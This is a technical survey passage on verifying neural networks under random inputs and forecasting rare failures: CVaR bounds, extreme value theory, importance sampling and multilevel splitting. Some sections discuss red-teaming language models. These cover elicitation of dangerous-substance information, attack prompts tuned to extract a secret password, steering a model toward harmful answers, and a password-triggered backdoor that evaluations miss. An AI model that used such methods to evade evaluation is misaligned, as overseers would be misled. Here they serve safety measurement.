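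For Gaussian noise the weighted sum is exactly normal, but the resulting figure is only an estimate, because the linear bound holds only while every pixel stays within r and Gaussian noise is unbounded. *PROVEN* keeps each pixel's standard deviation to at most r/3, so that 99.7% of the noise falls within r. The remaining 0.3% is already thirty times the 0.01% failure probability in the table. With 784 independent pixels, each with a standard deviation of r/3, all of them stay within r only 12% of the time. A valid bound would need to use a region that contains nearly all noisy images and count every image outside it as a failure.

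### Confidence ellipsoids and the price of dropping normality

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, choose an ellipsoid that contains the random input with probability at least p, then prove that the network maps the whole ellipsoid into a safe set. The output is therefore safe with probability at least p, even if every input outside the ellipsoid gives an unsafe output.

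For n inputs with mean μ and covariance Σ, the ellipsoid contains the points with

(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ k²,

so k is its radius in standard deviations. If the inputs are normal, k² is the value that a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom stays below with probability p. If the analyst knows only the mean and covariance, a version of Chebyshev's inequality gives k² = n/(1 − p). For two inputs the radii are:

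| Required probability | k, normal inputs | k, any inputs with this mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| 99.9% | 3.7 | 45 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 6.4 | 44,721 |

The price is modest at 95% and prohibitive at 10⁻⁹. The same thing happens with a single quantity, such as the error of the distance network. For any variable with a finite variance, Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's, limits the probability of a value k or more standard deviations above the mean to

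1/(1 + k²).

At 6 standard deviations this bound is 2.7%, compared with a probability of 10⁻⁹ for a normal variable. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ requires a margin of about 31,600 standard deviations. The distance network's errors have a standard deviation of half a metre, so the car would have to allow for an overestimate of nearly 16 kilometres.

This bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because one distribution reaches it exactly. That distribution takes the value 6 with probability 1/37 and the value −1/6 otherwise, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. Real distance errors are almost certainly distributed very differently. Even the heavy-tailed Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom needs a margin of only about 600 standard deviations. To get a usable margin at such small probabilities, an analyst has to add some knowledge of the distribution's shape,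 as navigation engineers do when they choose an overbound.

### Proving that the ellipsoid stays safe

Fazlyab and colleagues still have to show that the network maps the ellipsoid into the safe set, which is NP-hard in general. They replace each ReLU, y = max(0, x), with three conditions that together are equivalent to it:

- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y² = xy

The proof also uses a condition for each pair of neurons, (y_j − y_i)² ≤ (y_j − y_i)(x_j − x_i), which holds because ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input. All the conditions are linear or quadratic, so a solver can multiply each by an adjustable weight and add them up. The proof is complete if some choice of weights shows that every input in the ellipsoid gives an output inside a second ellipsoid.

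Finding the weights and the smallest such output ellipsoid means solving a semidefinite programme, a convex optimization problem whose unknowns include matrices with no negative eigenvalues. The weighted sum of the conditions allows some outputs that the real network can't produce, so the output ellipsoid may be larger than necessary, but it is never too small. Fazlyab and colleagues' experiment used random networks with two inputs, two outputs and up to 50 hidden neurons. The inputs were normal, so the experiment doesn't show how the Chebyshev version performs.

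### Limiting the average loss in the tail

A limit on how often a network fails ignores how bad the failures are. Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, uses the same quadratic conditions to limit severity too. The ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean μ and covariance Σ, heavy-tailed ones included. For a loss L and a risk level ε, the worst-case CVaR is the highest average loss over the worst fraction ε of cases that any distribution in the set can produce:

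worst-case CVaR = min over β of { β + (1/ε) · max over P of E_P[max(L − β, 0)] }.

Here β is a threshold. The second term adds the average excess above β, divided by ε because only a fraction ε of cases counts.

The maximum over this infinite set of distributions can be computed exactly when L is a quadratic function of the input. The solver looks for another quadratic function that is never below zero and never below L − β. The average of any quadratic function depends only on the mean and covariance, so it is the same for every distribution in the set. This average is an upper bound on the expected excess under all of them, and the lowest such bound equals the maximum. The solver finds it with a small semidefinite programme.

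For a single quantity with mean zero, the worst-case CVaR is σ·√((1 − ε)/ε), where σ is the standard deviation. If the distance network's mean error is zero, the average overestimate in the worst 1% of cases is 1.3 metres under a normal distribution, 2.0 metres under the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, and at most 5.0 metres under any distribution with the same standard deviation. A designer might well be able to tolerate a 5.0-metre margin, but at ε = 10⁻⁹ the bound is again nearly 16 kilometres.

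Kishida carries the limit through a network in four steps:

1. Choose a quadratic loss for the input whose worst-case CVaR is at most zero. With mean zero and n inputs, xᵀΣ⁻¹x − n/ε is one such loss.
2. Write the safety requirement as a quadratic loss for the output that is positive when the output is unsafe.
3. Describe the activation functions with the quadratic conditions of Fazlyab and colleagues.
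4. Use a semidefinite programme to find weights which prove that the output loss never exceeds the input loss, for any input at all.

CVaR can't rise when the loss falls or stays the same in every case, so the output loss also has a worst-case CVaR of at most zero. The output is therefore unsafe with probability at most ε under every distribution in the ambiguity set. A few very bad outputs also have to be balanced by safe ones within the worst fraction ε.

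### Two experiments with different tails

Kishida first tested a controller, a network with three hidden neurons, on a simple system with a two-dimensional state. The programme searches for an ellipse that bounds the state one step later. Kishida drew the current state from uniform, normal and Student-t distributions, all with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. Disturbances that act at every step are harder to handle because their effects build up.

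At ε = 0.1, the region for the current state has a radius of 2.24 and would hold 99.995% of a normal distribution. A radius of 1.07 would be enough to hold 90%. Some of the Student-t samples fell outside the computed ellipses, which is consistent with the guarantee because it allows exceptions.

Kishida also proves that, for ellipsoids of this kind, the CVaR method and the Chebyshev method of Fazlyab and colleagues give identical regions when p = 1 − ε. An analyst who has already computed a Chebyshev ellipsoid therefore gets the limit on tail severity without further computation. The CVaR method has the practical advantage of also working with regions that aren't ellipsoids, such as the flat-sided regions in which a classifier assigns a particular label.

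In the second experiment, Kishida trained a network with 64 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 10 outputs to recognize digits in images of 8 by 8 pixels. It reached 98% accuracy. Kishida then generated random inputs from six distributions, each with the mean and covariance of the images of the digit 6, and recorded the score for 6 minus the highest score for any other digit:

| Input distribution | Misclassified | Average margin | Average margin in the worst 20% |
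|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0% | 8.11 | 6.45 |
| Normal | 0.0% | 7.12 | 4.28 |
| Lognormal | 1.4% | 7.42 | 3.87 |
| Weibull | 1.5% | 7.32 | 3.83 |
| Power law | 2.7% | 7.64 | 3.94 |
| Student-t | 5.7% | 5.84 | −0.09 |

An analyst who matched the mean and covariance and assumed normality would have predicted almost no errors, but the Student-t inputs caused errors in 5.7% of cases. The average margin doesn't reliably predict errors, since the power-law inputs have a higher average margin than the normal ones and still cause errors. Kishida describes the power-law tails as light to moderate, so a power law with a small tail index could cause many more errors. Kishida doesn't give the degrees of freedom of the Student-t distribution, which makes the 5.7% hard to compare with other results.

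The Student-t row also shows how a CVaR requirement differs from a limit on how often errors occur. The 5.7% error rate is well within a 20% limit, but the errors are large enough to pull the average margin over the worst 20% of cases just below zero, which fails a CVaR requirement at the same level. Kishida doesn't report whether the network passed the certificate's own test for these images. Unless the small negative figure is sampling error, no valid certificate could guarantee a positive average margin over all rival digits at ε = 0.2 for every distribution with this mean and covariance.

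### What the covariance method needs

The covariance has to exist, which rules out the Cauchy distribution and every power law with a tail index of 2 or less. The analyst also has to know the covariance, and, as with the mean, it can be much larger than the sample estimate if the sample misses a rare, extreme value. Kishida recommends allowing for uncertainty in the mean and covariance when choosing ε, and comparing the certificate with the average tail loss on fresh data. Both are sensible for moderate tails, but a value that rare will usually be absent from the fresh data too.

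Computation limits how large a network the method can handle. The main matrix in Kishida's programme has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, plus one. The digit network needs 97 rows and has 496 pairs of hidden neurons. A network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons would need 2,833 rows and have about a million pairs within its layers. Leaving out the pair conditions makes the programme smaller but the bound looser. Using CVaR adds little computation, since the programme for the network is essentially the one Fazlyab and colleagues already developed.

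### Inputs with no variance

Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, propagate Cauchy as well as normal inputs. Both distributions are stable, so a weighted sum of independent Cauchy variables is again Cauchy. A Cauchy distribution has no standard deviation, but it has a scale γ, the distance from the centre within which half the probability lies. If the inputs have scales γ_i and the weights are w_i, the sum has scale

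|w₁|γ₁ + |w₂|γ₂ + … + |w_n|γ_n.

For independent Cauchy errors, the absolute weights add up as they do for an attacker who can change every pixel, so independence gives none of the protection it gives in *PROVEN*. The average of 784 such errors is as widely spread as a single one, while for normal errors the spread would shrink by a factor of 28.

This rule is exact for the matrix step of a layer. For ReLU, Petersen and colleagues leave the distribution unchanged if its centre is at or above zero and replace it with the constant zero otherwise. They prove that for a single ReLU this is the best normal or Cauchy approximation in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a whole network, the method is equivalent to replacing the network with its tangent at the original input. If J is the matrix of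 the network's derivatives at that input, normal inputs with covariance Σ give an output covariance of JΣJᵀ.

The approximation is fast and often accurate. On small networks with four ReLU layers, the total variation distance from the true output distribution averaged 0.021 for normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.126 for a standard deviation of 1. The method also runs on ResNet-18, an image network far too large for Kishida's programme. The accuracy tables in the main text all use normal inputs, so they don't measure its accuracy on Cauchy inputs.

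A distance of 0.021 is far too large for rare failures, because an event with an estimated probability of 10⁻⁹ could have a true probability of 2%. The best approximation for one ReLU can also miss failures. If a neuron's input is Cauchy with centre −1 and scale 1, the input is positive a quarter of the time, but the approximation always makes the neuron's output zero. A failure that requires the output to be positive would then get an estimated probability of zero.

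Heavy tails also make the tangent approximation less reliable. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) uses a similar linear approximation for leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, and finds that the error is proportional to the size of the perturbation. Cauchy noise produces very large perturbations fairly often, and those are the ones that matter for safety. Petersen and colleagues use Cauchy distributions for a less demanding task. They rank a digit classifier's predictions by uncertainty so that it can decline to answer when given a letter, and Cauchy scores did slightly better than normal ones.

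Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, avoid the tangent approximation. They represent each distribution by its characteristic function, the average of e^(itX) as a function of the real number t, which exists even when the mean doesn't. They then compute the effect of ReLU by evaluating a known formula on a fine grid. For a small random network with Cauchy inputs, they estimated a 23.6% probability of a safe output, compared with 27.9% from direct simulation.

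Some of that error would remain even with a finer grid, because the calculation multiplies the characteristic functions of the neurons in a layer. This is correct only if the neurons are independent, and neurons that share inputs usually aren't. If two identical neurons feed the output with opposite signs, they cancel exactly, but the calculation would treat their difference as random. The result is therefore an estimate, even though the calculation needs no variance.

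### Bounds from samples

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, prove a bound for any input distribution and any network by sampling. The analyst draws N independent inputs, runs the network on them, and fits a shape, such as a circle or an ellipse, that contains all the outputs. If the fitting problem is convex and

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + q),

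where q is the number of adjustable parameters in the shape, then with probability at least 1 − δ a new output falls inside the shape with probability at least 1 − ε. If the shape lies entirely within the safe set, the network is safe with the same probability.

Their example network has five inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers, with 35 and 30 neurons. They fit an ellipse with an adjustable centre and size, so q = 3. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula requires 291 samples, and a laptop solved the problem in about 15 seconds. However, they used the same 291 outputs to set the ellipse's proportions, which the theorem doesn't allow for. Using a separate batch of samples to set the proportions would repair the proof.

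The tightest shape around the outputs can fail to show that a network is safe. Anderson and Sojoudi give an example in which the network is always safe, but the smallest circle around its outputs extends into the unsafe region. They therefore let the analyst accept a looser fit to gain distance from the unsafe region. When safety depends on a single score, the shape can be a lower limit on that score, with q = 1. At ε = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, this needs about 11 billion samples, compared with 4.6 billion for the zero-failure bound, because the analyst chooses the limit after seeing the outputs.

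Pilipovsky and colleagues tested this bound on their Cauchy example, where the network's output exceeds −17.4 with probability 95%. The bound, computed from 501 samples, is meant to give a level that the output exceeds at least that often. Over 500 repetitions, it gave −75 at best and −3,298 on average. That average is misleading because the lowest of 501 samples from such a distribution has no finite mean, so a few enormous values dominate. A typical result would be around −600, which is valid but very loose.

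The limit is loose because it uses the lowest sample, and an analyst can tighten it without assuming anything about the tail. The seventh-lowest of 501 samples is also a valid limit at the same confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵, by the binomial distribution. In this example it would typically be around −65. Ignoring the six lowest samples does not invalidate the limit, because the guarantee already allows 5% of outputs to fall below it.

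Anderson and Sojoudi's theorem covers any input distribution, but the analyst has to know that distribution or have a good model of it, as with the certificates based only on counting. If the analyst draws the inputs from a fitted normal distribution and the real noise is Student-t, the guarantee is correct only for the normal model.

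## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

Developers seldom have the billions of tests needed to measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate. They can extrapolate from their most extreme test results using a curve that describes only the tail, whereas RoMA fits one normal curve to all the results. Or they can generate test cases in which failures are common and then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for the oversampling. Neither approach assumes a normal distribution, but both need other assumptions.

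### What extreme value theory guarantees

Extreme value theory does for the largest of many values what the central limit theorem does for their average. Take the largest of n independent draws from one distribution, then shift and rescale it suitably as n grows. If the result approaches any limiting distribution (other than a constant), the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem allows only three families:

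- The Gumbel distribution is the limit for the normal, the exponential and many other light-tailed distributions. It is also the limit for some heavy-tailed ones, such as the log-normal.
- The Fréchet distribution is the limit for power-law tails, such as those of the Student-t.
- The reverse Weibull distribution is the limit for many distributions with a finite maximum, such as the uniform.

A second theorem covers all the values above a high threshold u. For the same distributions, the amount y by which a value exceeds u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

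P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ is the scale and ξ is the shape. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with index 1/ξ, so the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/3. A negative ξ means no value can exceed u by more than σ/|ξ|.

Extrapolations depend heavily on ξ. Suppose 1% of scores pass the threshold and the scale is 1:

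| ξ | Height of the one-in-a-million level above the threshold | Probability of a score more than 9.2 above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 9.2 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.3 | 49.5 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

An analyst with 10,000 scores has only 100 above this threshold. With 100 scores, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.1 when ξ is near 0, so an estimate of 0 is compatible with true values from −0.2 to 0.2. The one-in-a-million level ranges from 4.2 to 26.5 above the threshold across those values, even if the analyst knows the scale exactly.

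The theorems don't specify how high the threshold must be. Like RoMA, a generalized Pareto curve can also miss a rare failure region. If one input in a million falls in the region, 10,000 scores will almost certainly include none from it.

### CLEVER and hidden gradients

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the CLEVER score, an early use of extreme value theory for robustness. Like a Lipschitz certificate, the score divides the margin by L, here the greatest length of the margin's gradient within a chosen distance of the image. The resulting safe distance can't exceed the chosen distance.

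The true L of a large network is very hard to find. CLEVER estimates it by computing the gradient at random points near the image and fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest gradient lengths. The estimate is the distribution's finite maximum. The method needs no attack algorithm, and Weng and colleagues ran it on full-size ImageNet networks.

The estimated safe distance can be too high. With a margin of 2 and a true L of 4, the safe distance is 0.5. If the random points miss the steepest region and give an estimate of 1 for L, the estimated distance is 2. The theory also fits ReLU networks imperfectly. These networks have finitely many linear pieces, so the gradient takes finitely many values, and the largest of many draws from a finite set has no reverse Weibull limit. A smooth curve may still fit well when there are very many pieces, but the steepest piece can be too small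 for sampling to find.

Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that gradient masking inflates the CLEVER score. Gradients are masked when they are close to zero or otherwise uninformative even though small changes to the input can still flip the label. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the image to the network, the output is flat almost everywhere, with jumps where a pixel crosses from one level to the next. Random points land on the flat parts, so every sampled gradient is zero and the estimated safe distance is as large as the method allows. The theorem behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, but the jumps don't show up in the sampled gradients.

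In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replace the rounding step in such defences with a smooth approximation when they compute gradients. This works if the analyst knows which step hides the gradients.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply extreme value theory to a problem of scale. Developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may send it billions a day. A model's response is random, so a query that gets a harmless answer in testing may still get a harmful one later. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their Gumbel-tail method has four steps:

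1. Estimate p for each of m evaluation queries.
2. Convert each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in n exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

A straight line in step 3 means an exponential tail, so the method sets ξ to 0 instead of estimating it. The straight line also means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln(1/p) by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries begin at p = 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous 0.1% begin at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast p for the worst query is then 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000,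 and 6.5% among a million.

Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel assumption by analogy with training, where a model's loss falls predictably as computation increases. The analogy is a reason to try the assumption but doesn't prove it. The assumption holds exactly if p is uniform between 0 and 1. But if a safeguard kept p below 0.5 for every query, the scores would have a maximum, and a long enough extrapolation would predict scores above it.

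The main experiments covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the results for larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores, which tests the kind of extrapolation RoMA relies on. The table gives average absolute errors in orders of magnitude.

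| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Probability of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The normal curve underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for safety. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were still rough, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. They did better with more data, and 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

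Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model to compute, but a real harmful answer could be worded in many ways. In a smaller test on responses that contained a key term from the instructions, Jones and colleagues estimated p from 100 to 500 sampled responses per query. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 0.5.

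No test by Jones and colleagues extrapolated over more than three orders of magnitude. They write that forecasts for billions of queries need "only slightly more extrapolation" on their plot, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and the line could bend anywhere in that range.

### When the line fails, and training a model to fit it

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate the error of the straight-line forecast into three parts:

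- **Noise.** Ten scores never determine the line exactly. Even if the true tail is perfectly straight, this error remains, and with the usual plotting method it makes forecasts too high on average.
- **Curvature.** If the tail of the scores is heavier than exponential, the forecast tends to be too low, and if it is lighter, too high.
- **Missing kinds of query.** If the evaluation set happens to lack a rare, high-risk kind of query that deployment contains, the line describes only the other queries and the forecast can be far too low.

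They tested real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection and scored each prompt by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried, with sizes from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though both sets were random samples from the same pool.

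A better curve can't make up for missing queries if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of training queries into a small evaluation set and a large mock deployment set, forecast the highest scores in the mock deployment set from the evaluation set, and train the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

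A model could learn to make its forecasts accurate by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses only training signals that would lower a score.

The main language experiment was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that an optimization algorithm had tuned against the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the error by less than a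 factor of 6.

In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid with occasional traps. The method's factor was 14, no better than the 15 for ordinary training for higher reward. When Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts afterwards, the factors rose to 52 for their method and 26 for ordinary training.

The gains on the toxic prompts were smaller. The first training runs on these prompts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version preserved the replies and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which cuts the typical error by a little under half. All these tests used new examples of kinds covered in training, so they don't show that forecasts would hold for a new kind of attack.

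### Importance sampling

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by drawing test cases from a proposal distribution q in which failures are common. Each failure x gets weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the distribution the analyst cares about, and each success gets weight zero. The average weight over all test cases is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under p.

Suppose the distance network's errors are normal with a standard deviation of half a metre. An overestimate of more than 3 metres then has probability 10⁻⁹. An analyst can instead simulate errors from a normal distribution centred on 3 metres, so that half of them are failures, each with a weight of at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. A thousand draws estimate the failure probability with a relative standard error of about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 150 billion draws for the same precision.

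In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities for complete responses, which Jones and colleagues found computationally demanding. They first show that testing a single response per request can miss many failures. On 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

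Their proposal distribution is an unsafe version of the same model. They add a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm. The comparison left out queries for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't validate the much smaller probabilities that the method sometimes produces.

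### How a few large weights ruin an estimate

The normal proposal that worked well for the distance network fails if the errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The true failure probability is then 9.5 × 10⁻⁴, and more than a quarter of it comes from overestimates above 4.65 metres. About 60% of the time, a thousand draws from the proposal include no value that large, so the estimate is usually too low. But a single draw at 5.5 metres would have a weight of about 29 and push the estimate to at least 30 times the true value. The estimator has infinite variance because the proposal's tail is lighter than the Student-t's.

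The problem gets worse when a failure involves many random steps, because the weights multiply. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, simulated an automatic braking system that crashes only if its obstacle detector misses the car ahead many times in a row. They compared a naive proposal with one that learned, over ten rounds of simulation, how to make likely crashes happen:

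| Proposal | Crashes | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Naive | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The naive proposal produced many crashes, but nearly all of them came from sequences of misses that the real detector would almost never produce. The sample lacked the more likely sequences, which account for most of the crash probability. With 100 runs, the standard error was only 18% of the estimate, but with 1,000 runs the estimate was 18,000 times as large. A standard error computed from the observed weights can't account for large weights that haven't appeared in the sample.

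Nobody knows the true crash probability in this simulation, so the adaptive figure is unconfirmed too. It also relies on the strong assumption that the simulated detector's misses are independent once the position, type and visibility of the car ahead are known. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that weather and time of day also affect detection but are missing from their model. Fog could therefore raise the real crash probability by many orders of magnitude, as low sun does in the distance network example.

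Mixing some of the original distribution into the proposal limits the weights. If half of each word's probability comes from the original language model, the weight for one word is at most 2, but the limit for 100 words is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Angell and colleagues therefore also consider using the unsafe model only for the opening of a response and the original model for the rest. If the opening is ten words long, the limit falls to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

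### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. The analyst needs a score that rises as the system gets closer to failure, such as a wrong label's lead over the correct one. The procedure is:

1. Draw a population of random inputs and set a threshold that, say, the top tenth of them pass.
2. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of those that passed.
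3. Move each copy at random, rejecting moves that fall below the threshold, so that the population spreads out over the inputs that pass.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches failure, then multiply the shares that passed.

Nine levels, each with a conditional probability of one in ten, give a probability of 10⁻⁹. In the ideal case, where the random moves produce independent inputs at every level, a population of 1,000 estimates this probability with a relative standard error of about 28%. Ordinary sampling would need about 12 billion inputs to match that. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) identifies two practical difficulties: estimating the conditional probabilities efficiently and choosing the levels. The adaptive version chooses each level from the current population, as in step 1.

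Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). Like importance sampling, it assumes nothing about the shape of the score's tail, but the analyst must supply the input distribution. The score must also rise as inputs get closer to a failure. If a network fails in a small isolated region surrounded by low scores, the population may move towards other inputs and miss that region.

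### Searching for failures or extrapolating to them

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton, compares importance sampling with extrapolation. They ran small language models with one, two or four layers on random text from eight distributions, such as Python code or Spanish words. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token (a word or part of a word), with a true probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To check the estimates, they measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs per distribution, while each estimation method used only about 65,000. At 10⁻⁹, even the measured probability is based on only about four occurrences.

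Both importance sampling methods use gradients to find text that favours the target token. One changes each position independently, while the other moves through whole texts by a random walk. The simpler extrapolation method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, recombines parts of the activations from different samples. The table converts the published squared errors into typical errors, so 10 means estimates were typically off by a factor of 10.

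| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Fitted normal distribution | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The fitted normal distribution was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Even this result overstates how well the method would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's output using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer who needs an estimate doesn't have.

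The adjustment particularly helped importance sampling, which often returned zero for the rarest tokens because none of its samples produced them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* scores the methods without the adjustment and adds a new method that applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations. The new method usually had the smallest error when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate.

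Splitting on activations brings back a distributional assumption, because the method explores a fitted distribution of activations rather than the true one. In tuning, settings with a normal distribution had a median loss about five times that of matching settings with a Student-t. But the fitted Student-t treats the rescaled activations as independent of one another and can still have the wrong tail. The paper attributes some severe underestimates to this mismatch.

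Methods that search for failures can't estimate the probability of failures they can't find, a limit that extrapolation doesn't share. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output looks random. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random gives the right probability immediately. A search would also miss the misbehavior of a language model that misbehaves only after a secret password, but assuming randomness would be risky there because someone may have chosen the password and may use it.

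### Queries from a different source

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they leave other cases to future work. Angell and colleagues' forecasts for unseen queries rely on the same assumption. They generated 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases to an evaluation set and the rest to a deployment set. The forecasts were accurate, but if the split ignored which request each paraphrase came from, the evaluation set contained another paraphrase of the same request for nearly every "unseen" query. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set.

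Their own experiment with paraphrases suggests how badly the assumption can fail. For one request, they estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer with probability 5 × 10⁻¹² under the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ under the most harmful of the 25 paraphrases. The first estimate is too small to check by ordinary sampling, and the second is the highest of 25, but differences of several orders of magnitude were common across requests and models. A developer whose test queries are worded differently from real users' queries could therefore get a very misleading forecast, even if both sets of queries ask for the same things.

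Checking that the two sets of queries look similar overall doesn't solve this. Suppose one deployment query in a million is of a new and dangerous kind, and the evaluation queries include none. The two distributions are almost identical by most measures, and a sample of 1,000 will very rarely reveal the difference, but a billion deployment queries would contain about a thousand of the new kind. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures and still have arbitrarily different extremes in a large enough deployment.

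They also measured the effect in the password game, drawing the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch reduced it by a factor of about 59, almost as much as without a mismatch, but this training required a sample of the deployment prompts in advance.

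## Samples that are dependent or drawn from a changing source

If test cases depend on one another, a sample contains less information than the same number of independent cases would. A change in the distribution between testing and use can be a worse problem, because collecting more cases from the old distribution doesn't correct for it.

### What dependence does to a sample size

Suppose an analyst tests a language model on 1,000 questions about 50 passages of text, with 20 questions per passage. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. The intra-class correlation ρ measures this effect. It is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between groups, which here are passages. With m items in every group, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent items by a factor of

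1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1965 book by Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, and the 1,000 questions give about as much information as 149 independent ones. For a model that answers 80% of them correctly, the 95% error bar is ±6.4 percentage points instead of ±2.5.

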